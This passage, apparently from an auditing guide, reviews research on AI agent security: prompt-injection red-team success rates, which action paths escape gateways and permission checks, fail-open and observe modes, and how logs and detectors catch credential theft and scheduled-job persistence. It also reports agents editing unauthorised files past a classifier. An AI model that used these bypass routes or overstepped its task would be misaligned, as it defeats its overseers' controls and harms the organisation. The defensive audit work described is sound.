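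On average, five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt each and 80% of the time with 25 attempts at each attack. If every task had had the same 57% chance on each attempt, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded. The 80% average suggests that the tasks differed a great deal. For example, the average would be 80% if four tasks always succeeded within 25 attempts and the fifth never did.

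The figures for Opus 4.6 follow the same pattern. In the graphical interface, the success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the 17.8% figure would have badly underestimated a persistent attacker, but extrapolating from it as if attempts were identical and independent would have predicted near-certain success.

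An auditor should repeat each attack and report the results for each harmful operation separately. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The file theft succeeded less often than average, but it would do far more damage. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was likely to succeed and also serious, since the script could enable further attacks.

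The number of times a test attack should be repeated depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make. Anyone can post issues repeatedly on a public GitHub project, so if an agent summarises them every morning, an attacker gets a new attempt each day. An attacker who has to get a document past a human reviewer may have only one or two chances.

### What remains untested

Testing an agent with a fixed set of attacks shows how well it resists those attacks, but real attackers can change theirs. CAISI's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the upgraded Sonnet. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

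CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a similar result from a later, larger public competition, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. An auditor should therefore assume that someone will eventually get the model to cooperate, and test the controls around it.

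Rare states are hard to reach even without an adaptive attacker. The one vulnerability AgentFuzz missed in its sample was in Devika, a coding agent that stored the harmful input during one exchange and passed it to a dangerous function in the next. AgentLens can find some flaws of this kind, but its five-turn limit excludes any that take longer to develop, such as slow memory poisoning. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, is not much help here. *VeriGrey* (2026) explains that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on which tools the model chooses, so running more branches of the code need not reveal more of what the agent can do.

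Repeating the test more times is an impractical way to solve this problem. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 30,000 independent tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If the auditor knows the rare state, they can set it up directly, for instance by planting the note in memory and starting a new session.

AgentLens starts its paths at inputs that an attacker controls, so it does not cover accidents or overstepping, which need separate tests. An auditor can test for both without any malicious text. To test for accidents, the auditor can give the copy an ordinary clean-up task with two similarly named databases. To test for overstepping, the auditor can block a legitimate task and see whether the agent looks for a way around the block.

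These results apply only to the version the auditor tested. A new model may resist the saved attacks but have other weaknesses, as the upgraded Sonnet did, so rerunning an old test set after an update can show a falsely reassuring trend. The risk of switching to a less robust model is more predictable. In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold. An organisation that moves an agent to a less robust model to save money should therefore start by testing the attacks that worked on the old one.

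Even if nothing changes, an attacker with continuing access can behave normally until the test is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule this out, so someone has to keep watching the agent after the audit ends.

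## What measuring a control's coverage can show

When a control stops a test attack, the auditor learns that the control works on one action path. Most agents have several paths, and a control can check only the actions that pass through it. In the OpenClaw example, suppose the organisation puts a gateway between the harness and the GitHub server. The gateway checks the harmless call that fetches the issues, but not the upload of the stolen credentials, which goes straight from the shell to the internet. Researchers have begun to measure directly which paths a control covers.

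### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. They compare these with eight arrangements of controls:

- no control at all
- a gateway that checks tool calls sent over HTTP, the protocol of the web
- the same gateway, with all other outgoing connections blocked
- the same again, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway
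- the harness's own permission checks
- permission checks and an HTTP gateway together
- a policy engine inside the agent's process, which checks the arguments of each tool call
- a control in the operating system's kernel, which handles file, process and network operations

An action is "checked" if the control evaluates it, "bypassed" if it takes effect without being evaluated, and "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a firewall rule, blocks it. For some paths the outcome depends on how the organisation has connected the parts. The table gives the expected outcomes for four of the eight arrangements.

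| Path | HTTP gateway | Harness permissions | Both | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the harness that changes only its memory | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Bypassed |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server over standard input and output | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server over another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
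| Subprocess, such as a shell command | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Delegation to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
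| Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| File or network operation by the harness's own code | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request to a local helper program, which may pass it on | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Background process that outlives its tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
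| Task submitted to a scheduler or other system service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

The kernel column assumes a control with a hook, or interception point, for every relevant operation, but real products have fewer. Two entries under "Both" look too pessimistic. If a gateway can sometimes check a tool that calls another server, or a request that isn't a tool call, adding permission checks should not remove that ability. Toyoda and colleagues do not explain the difference, so an auditor should treat both entries as "depends".

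### Why five paths escape

The last five paths in the table escape every placement above the kernel, including the four placements that the table leaves out. Harness permissions and in-process policy engines act when the harness dispatches a tool call, and gateways act when a request passes through them. A background process goes through the permission check once, at launch, and nothing checks its later operations. A scheduled task runs later, in a process that the harness did not start. A local helper acts on the agent's request in its own process. A tool server sends its request to the harness, so the harness never dispatches it. Adding a second gateway or a stricter permission mode would not cover these paths.

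The harness's own file operations are a less clear case. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example of that path. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asks the user before it modifies a file, so its permission system can check at least those edits. An auditor should therefore test the table's entries in each product before including them in a report.

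Direct network connections also bypass the same checks, but an organisation can prevent them by blocking outgoing traffic. Blocking the traffic may be better than checking it, because it makes the credential upload unreachable.

### Measuring with the kernel as witness

The guardscope software tests these predictions on a running deployment:

1. It starts the harness, the control and a separate sensor that records kernel events.
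2. It sends an action that the control's policy must refuse. Counting begins only after the control has refused the action and the refusal has appeared in its log.
3. It replays a fixed set of 15 actions through the harness. No model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
4. It compares the control's log with the kernel's records. If the kernel recorded an action and the control logged no decision about it, the action bypassed the control. If the control logged a refusal, the kernel's records must contain no trace of the action.

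The refusal in step 2 is worth copying in any audit because a control can be running without enforcing anything. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes several such states for the toolkit, which Toyoda and colleagues used as their main gateway. The toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy or if it is in permissive mode, which Microsoft intends for development. A developer can also import the toolkit without configuring it and wrongly believe that it governs the agent. In all three states the control would not refuse the forbidden action, so the auditor would know about the problem before counting anything.

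Microsoft lists a fourth state that this check could miss, in which a policy forbids a tool by name but does not stop the same tool registered under a different name. The auditor should therefore compare the names in the policy with those in the running agent's tool list.

### What the controls missed

Together, harness permissions and a gateway checked all 7 tool calls, but the other 8 of the 15 actions took effect unchecked. Those 8 wrote files, started processes, opened network connections and accessed credentials. The table lists subprocesses as checked, but the harness's own code, not a dispatched tool call, started the processes in this test.

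The kernel control was ActPlane, which can also refuse actions. It checked 7 actions, allowing 6 and killing a forbidden process as it started. It missed all 7 tool calls and one network message sent over UDP, a protocol its hooks did not fully cover. An organisation relying on the table would have expected a kernel control to check the tool calls too.

The permission checks covered exactly the tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane covered seven of the eight actions that the permission checks missed. Running both should therefore leave only the UDP message unchecked, although Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination. Adding the gateway to the permission checks covered no further actions, because those checks already covered every tool call.

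A second control on the same path can still add useful information. Harness permissions can use the tool's name, its arguments and the session so far. A gateway has the full request and its headers. A kernel control has file paths and network addresses, but it has no record of which tool or session caused the operation, and it picks up activity from unrelated programs. A kernel control alone could not apply a rule such as "this agent may read customer files only while handling that customer's case", because the rule depends on session information.

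Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products by placement, mostly from documentation. Gateways formed the largest group, although the basic HTTP gateway is certain to check only one of the 15 paths.

The measurements covered 15 actions, which used only 4 of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local tool calls over standard input and output, operations by the harness's own code, and direct network connections. The rest of the table, including every "depends", is untested analysis, and the list of paths may also be incomplete. ActPlane failed to load on two of the kernel versions tested, so an auditor should repeat the refusal test after every operating system update.

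### Actions hidden inside permitted ones

A control can be on the path of a shell command and still miss what the command does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 190 recorded sequences of agent actions, of which 114 broke a rule. A third of the violations happened directly in a tool call. In another third, the agent wrote a script and then ran it, and in the rest, the forbidden step was inside a file that looked harmless.

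ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three controls that inspect tool calls detected 34–40%, roughly what a control would detect if it caught the direct violations and little else. Zheng and colleagues built both ActPlane and the test, so the exact figures may favour their system, but the reason for the difference is convincing. A filter that looks for `git commit` in a tool call won't find the command if it's inside a script that the call runs, such as `finish.sh`.

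Kernel controls also miss some unsafe actions. In a separate test on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those. In some of the other 28, the harm was in the text of a message or file, and in others it took place inside a separate service that ActPlane's hooks did not cover, for instance as a change to the service's database. If an agent can delete customer records through a remote server, the server's permissions are a better place for the control.

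Gaps in coverage also matter when nobody is attacking. Claude Code's auto mode replaces the human approver with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may run. Anthropic lets file edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because they are routine and developers can review them through version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old jobs on a shared computer cluster. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of them (37%) were file edits the classifier never evaluated. Of those edits, 51 affected things the user had not authorised.

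When the command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent opened the file that listed the jobs and deleted the entry. It was not trying to evade the classifier. The researchers had put such files inside the project folder, so the share of harmful edits would probably be lower in an ordinary software project. An auditor can check for the same problem by looking in the agent's working folder for files that control something outside it, such as a deployment or a job queue. *Metis* (2026), a paper on controlling tool calls, concludes more generally that a permission gate should report which effects it covers, because an agent can often produce the same effect with a different tool.

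### Checked actions can still be wrong

In guardscope, "checked" means only that the control evaluated the action, and its decision may still be poor. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier evaluated 160 actions. It allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. Even if Anthropic had sent every file edit to the classifier, it would probably have allowed many of the unsafe edits.

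Those error rates come from requests chosen to be hard. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a later Anthropic post, reports company research suggesting that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. This is plausible, since users approved 93% of the prompts they received. An organisation that replaces a careful reviewer with auto mode may still lose protection, and Anthropic advises against doing so for high-stakes infrastructure.

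Sometimes the control lacks the information for a good decision. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool. Auto mode allowed the requested command, but the compiled tool also overwrote a source file. A rival system first ran the command in a sandbox, compared the files before and after, and blocked the command. For commands that run compiled programs or unfamiliar scripts, a dry run like this lets the approver judge the command by its effects as well as its name.

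### Controls that judge but do not bind

A control can also make the right decision but have no effect because the harness does not act on that decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls the evaluation of an action "mediation" and the power to block or change it "enforcement". A product that provides only mediation can log a correct warning for every attack without preventing the attacks from succeeding.

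In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) measured the effect of letting a reviewer's safety warning stop an agent's run. The agents wrote a plan, reviewed it for problems and then revised it. An attacker inserted a harmful step into the plan and put it back after each revision. With the same reviewer, attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when the agent logged the warning and carried on, and 10.8% of the time when the warning stopped the run.

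Wang separates two probabilities. The reviewer flags an attack with probability p_d, and the system halts after a flag with probability p_e. The paper gives this lower bound on attack success:

attack success ≥ 1 − p_d × p_e

The measurements do not fit the bound. Wang estimates p_d at 0.71, so at least 29% of attacks should succeed when every flag stops the run (p_e = 1), but only 10.8% did. The bound assumes that every attack succeeds unless the system halts, and many attacks fail for other reasons. One correction is to multiply the right-hand side by the success rate without halting, 0.483. This gives 0.483 × 0.29, or about 14%, which is fairly close to the measured 10.8%.

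The corrected formula still supports Wang's main point about priorities, that an organisation should have its detector stop flagged runs before it pays for a better detector. If p_e is zero, raising the detection rate from 71% to 95% prevents no attacks. If every flag stops the run, the same improvement cuts attack success from about 14% to 2.4%.

A model's warning may not trigger a halt if the harness can't parse it. On tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks on Grok-4 still succeeded 47% of the time with halting switched on. The model often expressed its concerns in hedged prose, and in 87% of those runs the harness found no usable flag. The system wrongly halted only 4 of 250 harmless tasks, each time because the plan contained cautious wording such as a reminder to verify the user's permission.

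The success rates are weak evidence about real attackers, who can seldom write directly into an agent's plan. When Wang put the harmful instructions in tool output instead, attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time, even when the agent was not halted. Wang argues that every framework tested ignores such flags by default, but for two of the five, AutoGen and LangChain, Wang relied on reading old versions and simulating how they work. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, blocks flagged calls, and after three refusals in a row it stops the session and waits for a person.

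*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes two settings that can turn a binding control into an advisory one, and an auditor should look for both. In "observe" mode, the control evaluates each action and records a decision, but always lets the action go ahead. Organisations use this mode to introduce a policy without disrupting work, and may forget to switch it off. The other setting determines whether a control that can't reach a decision refuses the action (fail-closed) or allows it with an alert (fail-open). Shaw's system, Oathpost, fails open by default, even in its enforcing mode.

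Shaw found a case where this default mattered. Oathpost can apply one policy at four places: in the agent's code, at an MCP gateway, in a network proxy, and in a coding agent's tool-call hook. The four agreed in all 1,865 comparisons, apart from a defect in the hook. If an argument contained an integer of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more, the hook failed to process it and never checked the call against the policy. With fail-closed settings, the hook blocked the call but didn't record a decision. With the default settings, it didn't stop the call, and the only trace was an increase in a counter of missing records, so a hijacked agent could have avoided a spending limit by requesting an amount of 2⁵³ or more.

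Shaw found the defect with 1,360 generated test cases full of unusual values, after ordinary test cases had missed it. An auditor with less time can send one malformed call to each control and see whether the action runs. The auditor should also compare the call with the control's record of it. When Shaw deliberately made the system drop a call's arguments before the policy check, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and in those cases the fault showed only in the recorded request.

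### Exposing a tool and authorising its use

A control may also apply to every call and still check too little. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gates, which limit the tools a model may use, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether a specific call, with its values, may go ahead.

Suppose a payment agent has a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's income. Hidden text in a document leads the model to call the tool with an attacker's account number. A capability gate lets the call through because the tool is on the permitted list and the account number has the right format. Only checking the number against the merchant's known accounts would stop it. This is another confused deputy problem, because the model supplies both the request and the only evidence that anyone authorised it.

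Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call by default. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a fraudulent account change. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's remote server may have checks that aren't in the public code. An auditor who finds one of these frameworks should therefore ask where the organisation has added authorisation, and record a gap if nobody can point to it.

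Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless it passes every check in this order:

1. The tool is on the operator's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as account numbers, have approved values.
3. Any payment is a real number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
4. Calls that must not run twice carry a key that identifies duplicates.

The third check is worded this way because an early version accepted the special value "not a number", which a computer never treats as greater than a ceiling. The approved values must also come from somewhere the model cannot write to, or an injection that changes the account number could add the new number to the approved list.

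ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted to its refusals. Even if those 29 attempts were independent, the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 10%. An organisation can run a quick version of this test by scripting a call to a permitted tool with a forbidden value. If the call goes through, the organisation has a capability gate but no authorisation check on that value.

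Checking values does less against overstepping. In OpenAI's invoice example, ScopeGate's checks would allow the unrequested renewal if the vendor and the amount were within the limits. To stop it, the organisation would need a rule about purpose, such as requiring every payment to match an invoice a person has already accepted.

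## What logs and detectors can show

A control can block or miss an attack without anyone noticing. Whether someone notices depends on the deployment's logs and on its detectors, the programs that search those logs for signs of harm. An agent's actions leave traces in several logs, each covering a different part of the system.

### What each log records

| Log | What it records | What it misses |
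|---|---|---|
| Model inputs and outputs | The user's request, the content the agent read, and the model's replies | What happened on the machine after a reply |
| Tool calls | Each tool's name, arguments and result | What a script or background process did after the call started it |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, and when | Whether the approved action is the one that ran, and how many times it ran |
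| Identity and token use | Which credential a service accepted, and for what operation | Which agent or task used the credential, if several share it |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The reason for the connection and, because of encryption, usually the content |
| Kernel events | Files opened, programs started and connections made | The request behind them, and any changes inside a remote service |

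Logs often omit approvals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a rule checker. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. A useful approval log also counts executions, because an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times.

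Some organisations also log the reasoning a model writes as it plans. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, so this reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal.

### Linking a cause to its effect

Suppose that an agent runs a project's tests and the logs contain these entries:

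- 10:02:10, harness: the agent called the shell tool with `run_tests.sh`
- 10:02:12, kernel: a process opened the cloud credentials file
- 10:02:15, network: the machine sent 4 kilobytes to an outside address over an encrypted connection

The log entries could look the same in three different cases. Hidden text in a GitHub issue may have led the agent to add to the script a line that uploads the credentials. The tests may simply use the credentials to sign in to the company's cloud storage. Or the events may be unrelated, with a software updater making the connection.

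The logs lack provenance, a record of where data or an instruction came from and what it later influenced. The investigator needs to connect the issue to the script, and the file to the upload. Matching process numbers could rule out the updater but would not distinguish a theft from an ordinary sign-in.

Matching by time helps even less when the harm comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to install an hourly scheduled job. The agent exits, and an hour later the system's scheduler runs the job, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine. A tool that follows only the agent's processes would miss the connection because the agent did not start the scheduler.

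AgentLoupe, their monitoring tool, keeps the link in three steps:

1. It reads the traffic between the harness and the model before encryption and gives each new prompt a number.
2. The kernel attaches that number to the process acting on the model's reply, and to any process it starts.
3. When a numbered process writes a file, the file gets the number too. Any process that later opens or runs the file takes the number on, as do its network connections.

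In a test of the scheduled job, AgentLoupe logged the attacker's connection under the number of the conversation that created the job. It also linked a poisoned instruction file from one session to a command that ran in another. AgentLoupe added at most 8% to the running time of three ordinary tasks.

Those two attacks are the only evidence of how well the tracing works. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the numbers spread to unrelated activity or get lost. Because the numbers identify prompts rather than pieces of data, AgentLoupe could show in the test script example that the same request led to the file access and the upload, but not that the upload contained the credentials.

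### What a record has to contain

Nian and colleagues set out what an auditor needs to reach a defensible conclusion about an agent's action. In their main example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed information it shouldn't have. They list five requirements for the record:

| Requirement | The auditor's question | Example of a gap |
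|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query without its arguments or results |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the sub-agent that made the call, but not the agent that delegated the task |
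| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The agent's account can edit the log |

If a log has a gap in policy checkability, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the agent broke a rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule depends on, the rule can't be decided, however many events the log contains. The proof is simple, but it suggests a useful check that the auditor can run without waiting for an incident. For each rule, the auditor lists the fields needed to decide it and looks for them in a sample of the log.

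One scale for log integrity runs from 0 to 3. A level 0 log has no protection, and a level 1 log accepts new entries but prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones. At level 2, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. None of these levels proves that the system recorded every event. Someone who can rewrite a whole level 2 log can also recompute its fingerprints, so the auditor should check who has write access and whether a copy of the latest fingerprint exists elsewhere.

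Good records need not slow an agent down much. Aegis, a tool-call firewall from the same research group, writes signed, chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with 1–30 seconds for a typical model response. Aegis records the immediate caller but only part of the delegation chain. Nian and colleagues have not yet shown a complete audit in which one system meets all five requirements.

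### Failures between tool calls

On long tasks, an agent can go wrong without making a suspicious tool call. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory at step 3 and fails at step 18 as a result. Standard traces do not record how fresh a memory was.

Shah and Kathrotia trace such failures to transfers, the points where the harness moves information between the context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside environment. They review tests of three transfers that a log of tool calls would not cover:

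- **Compaction** replaces older parts of a long context with a summary. In one set of tests, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. An instruction such as "never email customers" can therefore disappear hours before the agent breaks it.
- **Consolidation** merges notes in long-term memory and can drop the limits that came with their source. A stranger's suggestion may then return as an established instruction. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.
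- **Rollback** returns the agent to an earlier state after a failed attempt, but may not restore everything. The server that runs the model can keep a cache of text it has already processed. In 25 of 63 cases, the cache from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision, even though the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record at each transfer, with the source of each piece of content, how far to trust it, what changed, and which constraints and approvals still apply. They compared these records with two ordinary kinds of log on 240 controlled runs, half of which contained a fault they had inserted:

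| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23% | 35% | 11% |
| Tool calls only | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Transfer records | 98% | 0% | 98% |

The transfer records are designed to expose the kinds of faults that were inserted, so 98% is probably too high for faults in general. The low scores of the other logs are more informative, because many organisations rely on such logs. The transfer records take up only about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand transfers, but the harness must also store the full text they refer to.

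An auditor can test whether a constraint survives compaction, and the test needs no new software. The auditor gives the agent a harmless constraint, fills the context until the harness summarises the conversation, and then assigns a task that is easier to complete by breaking the constraint. The auditor should also check whether the logs show when the constraint disappeared.

### What kernel data adds

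King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much kernel events help a detector. They ran 4,047 sessions of an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in a fresh container, and recorded the conversation, the list of available tools, and the requests that programs made to the operating system.

The sessions cover 17 threat models, most of which combine an entry route with a type of harm. King and colleagues regrouped these into 12 "mechanics" by what a sensor could observe. A poisoned file, a web page, a memory note and a user's own prompt can all lead to the same shell command, so those four threat models share one mechanic. This grouping helps auditors because one alert may cover several threat models.

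The table shows how well ten detectors, on average, separated harmful from harmless sessions. Each score is the probability that a detector rates a random harmful session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Mechanic | Conversation and tool list | Kernel data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected shell command | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Direct read of credentials | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
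| Secrets copied silently into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Resource exhaustion | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Poisoned audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Tampering with a tool's declared format | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False reference planted in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| File write directed by planted text | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
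| Data redirected to another address | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Manipulated preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Persistence built up in stages | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Kernel data helped most when a tool copied secrets into a log, because neither the read nor the write appeared in the conversation. It helped less with false references, which affect only the text. The score for poisoned audit logs is based on only 11 attacks.

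The detectors in the table had trained on, or received examples of, every mechanic. King and colleagues also tested them on families of attack left out of the training data and examples. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.70 with application data (the conversation and tool list), 0.75 with kernel data and 0.85 with both. More data does not always help, as the best detector, a fine-tuned Llama model, scored 0.92 with kernel data alone but 0.79 with both. The default rules of Falco, a common server monitoring tool, scored 0.57, so the rules an organisation already uses to monitor its servers may not detect attacks through agents.

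The researchers' method of counting successful attacks may favour kernel data. For 70 of the 141 attack designs, they used only the kernel record to decide whether the attack had worked. When they rescored the detectors on 239 attacks with evidence in the application data, the fine-tuned language models and the deep-learning detectors still did better on held-out families with kernel data. Any such bias therefore probably does not explain all of kernel data's advantage.

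Quiet attacks may be harder to detect than the averages suggest. The median harmful session started 7 programs, as many as the median harmless one, and the large differences were among the most extreme sessions. Neither kind of data revealed manipulated tool results, messages hidden in the timing of calls, or data hidden in blank spaces. The method links events to a session, not to a particular tool call, and it requires each session to have its own container. Monitoring an agent inside a code editor or desktop application would require a different sensor.

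A detector may also stop working when the harness changes. King and colleagues tested four detectors on sessions from a different agent and harness. Three scored 0.84 or higher, but one fell to 0.66. It relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code creates in every session but the other harness often doesn't.

### A detector in daily use

Uber has run a detection system for agents on its employees' laptops for over ten months. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, report that it covers more than 7,200 machines and 10,000 sessions a day. It works in three stages:

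1. A sensor on each laptop reads the files in which Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store their sessions. It collects prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results once an hour.
2. A fast model screens every session and dismisses those that look clearly harmless.
3. A slower model investigates the rest. It can read a tool's source code, look up known attacks and check company policy.

Before deployment, another set of agents generates attack variants and tests them in a sandbox. Variants that get past the detector become guidance for the slower model.

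The team built a benchmark of 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks, based partly on Uber's own experience. The attacks cover 17 techniques in five groups:

| Group | Techniques | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution, such as prompt injection | 6 | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse | 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Bypassing security controls | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Manipulating reasoning or data | 4 | 5 of 9 |
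| Disrupting operations | 2 | 4 of 4 |

ADR detected 28 of the 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms. It did poorly on permission abuse. That result rests on only five cases but is plausible, because an agent misusing a permission it has can look like one doing its job. Without the fast screening model, detection rose to about 80%, with two false alarms. The screening model had evidently dismissed some real attacks, although it was meant to pass on anything doubtful for further analysis.

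In daily use, 49% of the alerts that reached human analysts were false. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mainly Uber's own security teams running tests, and 34% were real problems, most often exposed credentials. These figures cover only sessions that raised an alert, so they do not measure how many attacks ADR missed.

Many of ADR's correct alerts came too late. Credentials had often left the company by the time ADR reported them, and almost an hour could pass before the sensor collected a session. Uber therefore added a hook that scans prompts for secrets and can block them before they reach the model. The hook flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were real.

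The sensor also depends on files that the agents' own software writes on the laptop. A coding agent with shell access may be able to change those files before the next hourly collection. An auditor should test whether it can before relying on the sensor to detect a hijacked agent.

### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still produce mostly false alerts, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 agent runs a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its detector catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it would produce about 1,000 false alerts and 8 correct ones.

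- True alerts: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- False alerts: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

The detector sends analysts about 1,008 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 84 hours a day. On Uber's benchmark, where 14% of the tasks are attacks, the same detector would produce about 34 real alerts and 3 false ones. A buyer who saw only the benchmark result would expect more than 90% of alerts to be real.

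Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more harmful runs would. If the detector still caught 8 of the 10 harmful runs but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless runs, 8 of about 18 alerts would be real. If it caught all 10 at its current false-positive rate, 10 of 1,010 alerts would be real.

Small benchmarks can't establish a false-alarm rate that low. ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be about 1.1%. The organisation can estimate the rate from its own traffic. Almost all runs are harmless, so the share of runs that raise an alert is usually close to the false-alarm rate. The auditor should ask for that share and for the number of alerts that analysts open.

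### Following a test signal to the responder

The most direct way to rate a signal is to set it off. The auditor triggers a harmless version of the mechanism and follows it through the organisation's real logs, alerts and staff. For the theft of credentials, the test runs like this:

1. Put a fake cloud credential where the agent can read it, and set up an outside address that the auditor controls.
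2. Have the agent read the file and send its contents to that address through the normal harness. Note when the upload finishes.
3. Find the entries in each log, note when they became searchable, and check whether they identify the task. If the harness log has no entry, kernel records can confirm that the action took place.
4. Note when an alert appears and whether it names the right agent and action.
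5. Note when a responder opens the alert and what they do.
6. Note when the agent stops, and when the service no longer accepts the credential.

The results might look like this:

| Event | Time after the upload |
|---|---|
| Log entries become searchable | 40 minutes |
| Alert appears | 52 minutes |
| Responder opens the alert | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Agent stops | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Service rejects the credential | 3 hours 5 minutes |

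This signal reaches "acted on", the highest of the four levels, but the response could only limit what a thief did after the first three hours. The longest delay was the 78 minutes before anyone opened the alert, so quicker responders would help the organisation more than a faster detector. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the time between a violation and the decision that it was a violation. An audit also needs the times of the steps after that decision, because people can see an alert and still fail to stop an incident.

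As few people as possible should know about the test in advance, because responders who are used to their own security team's exercises may recognise the fake credential and close the alert. The auditor should repeat the test at night or at a weekend. The auditor should also include a harmless task that looks similar, such as an ordinary sign-in with a real credential. If the harmless task raises the same alert as the test, responders will probably learn to ignore that alert.

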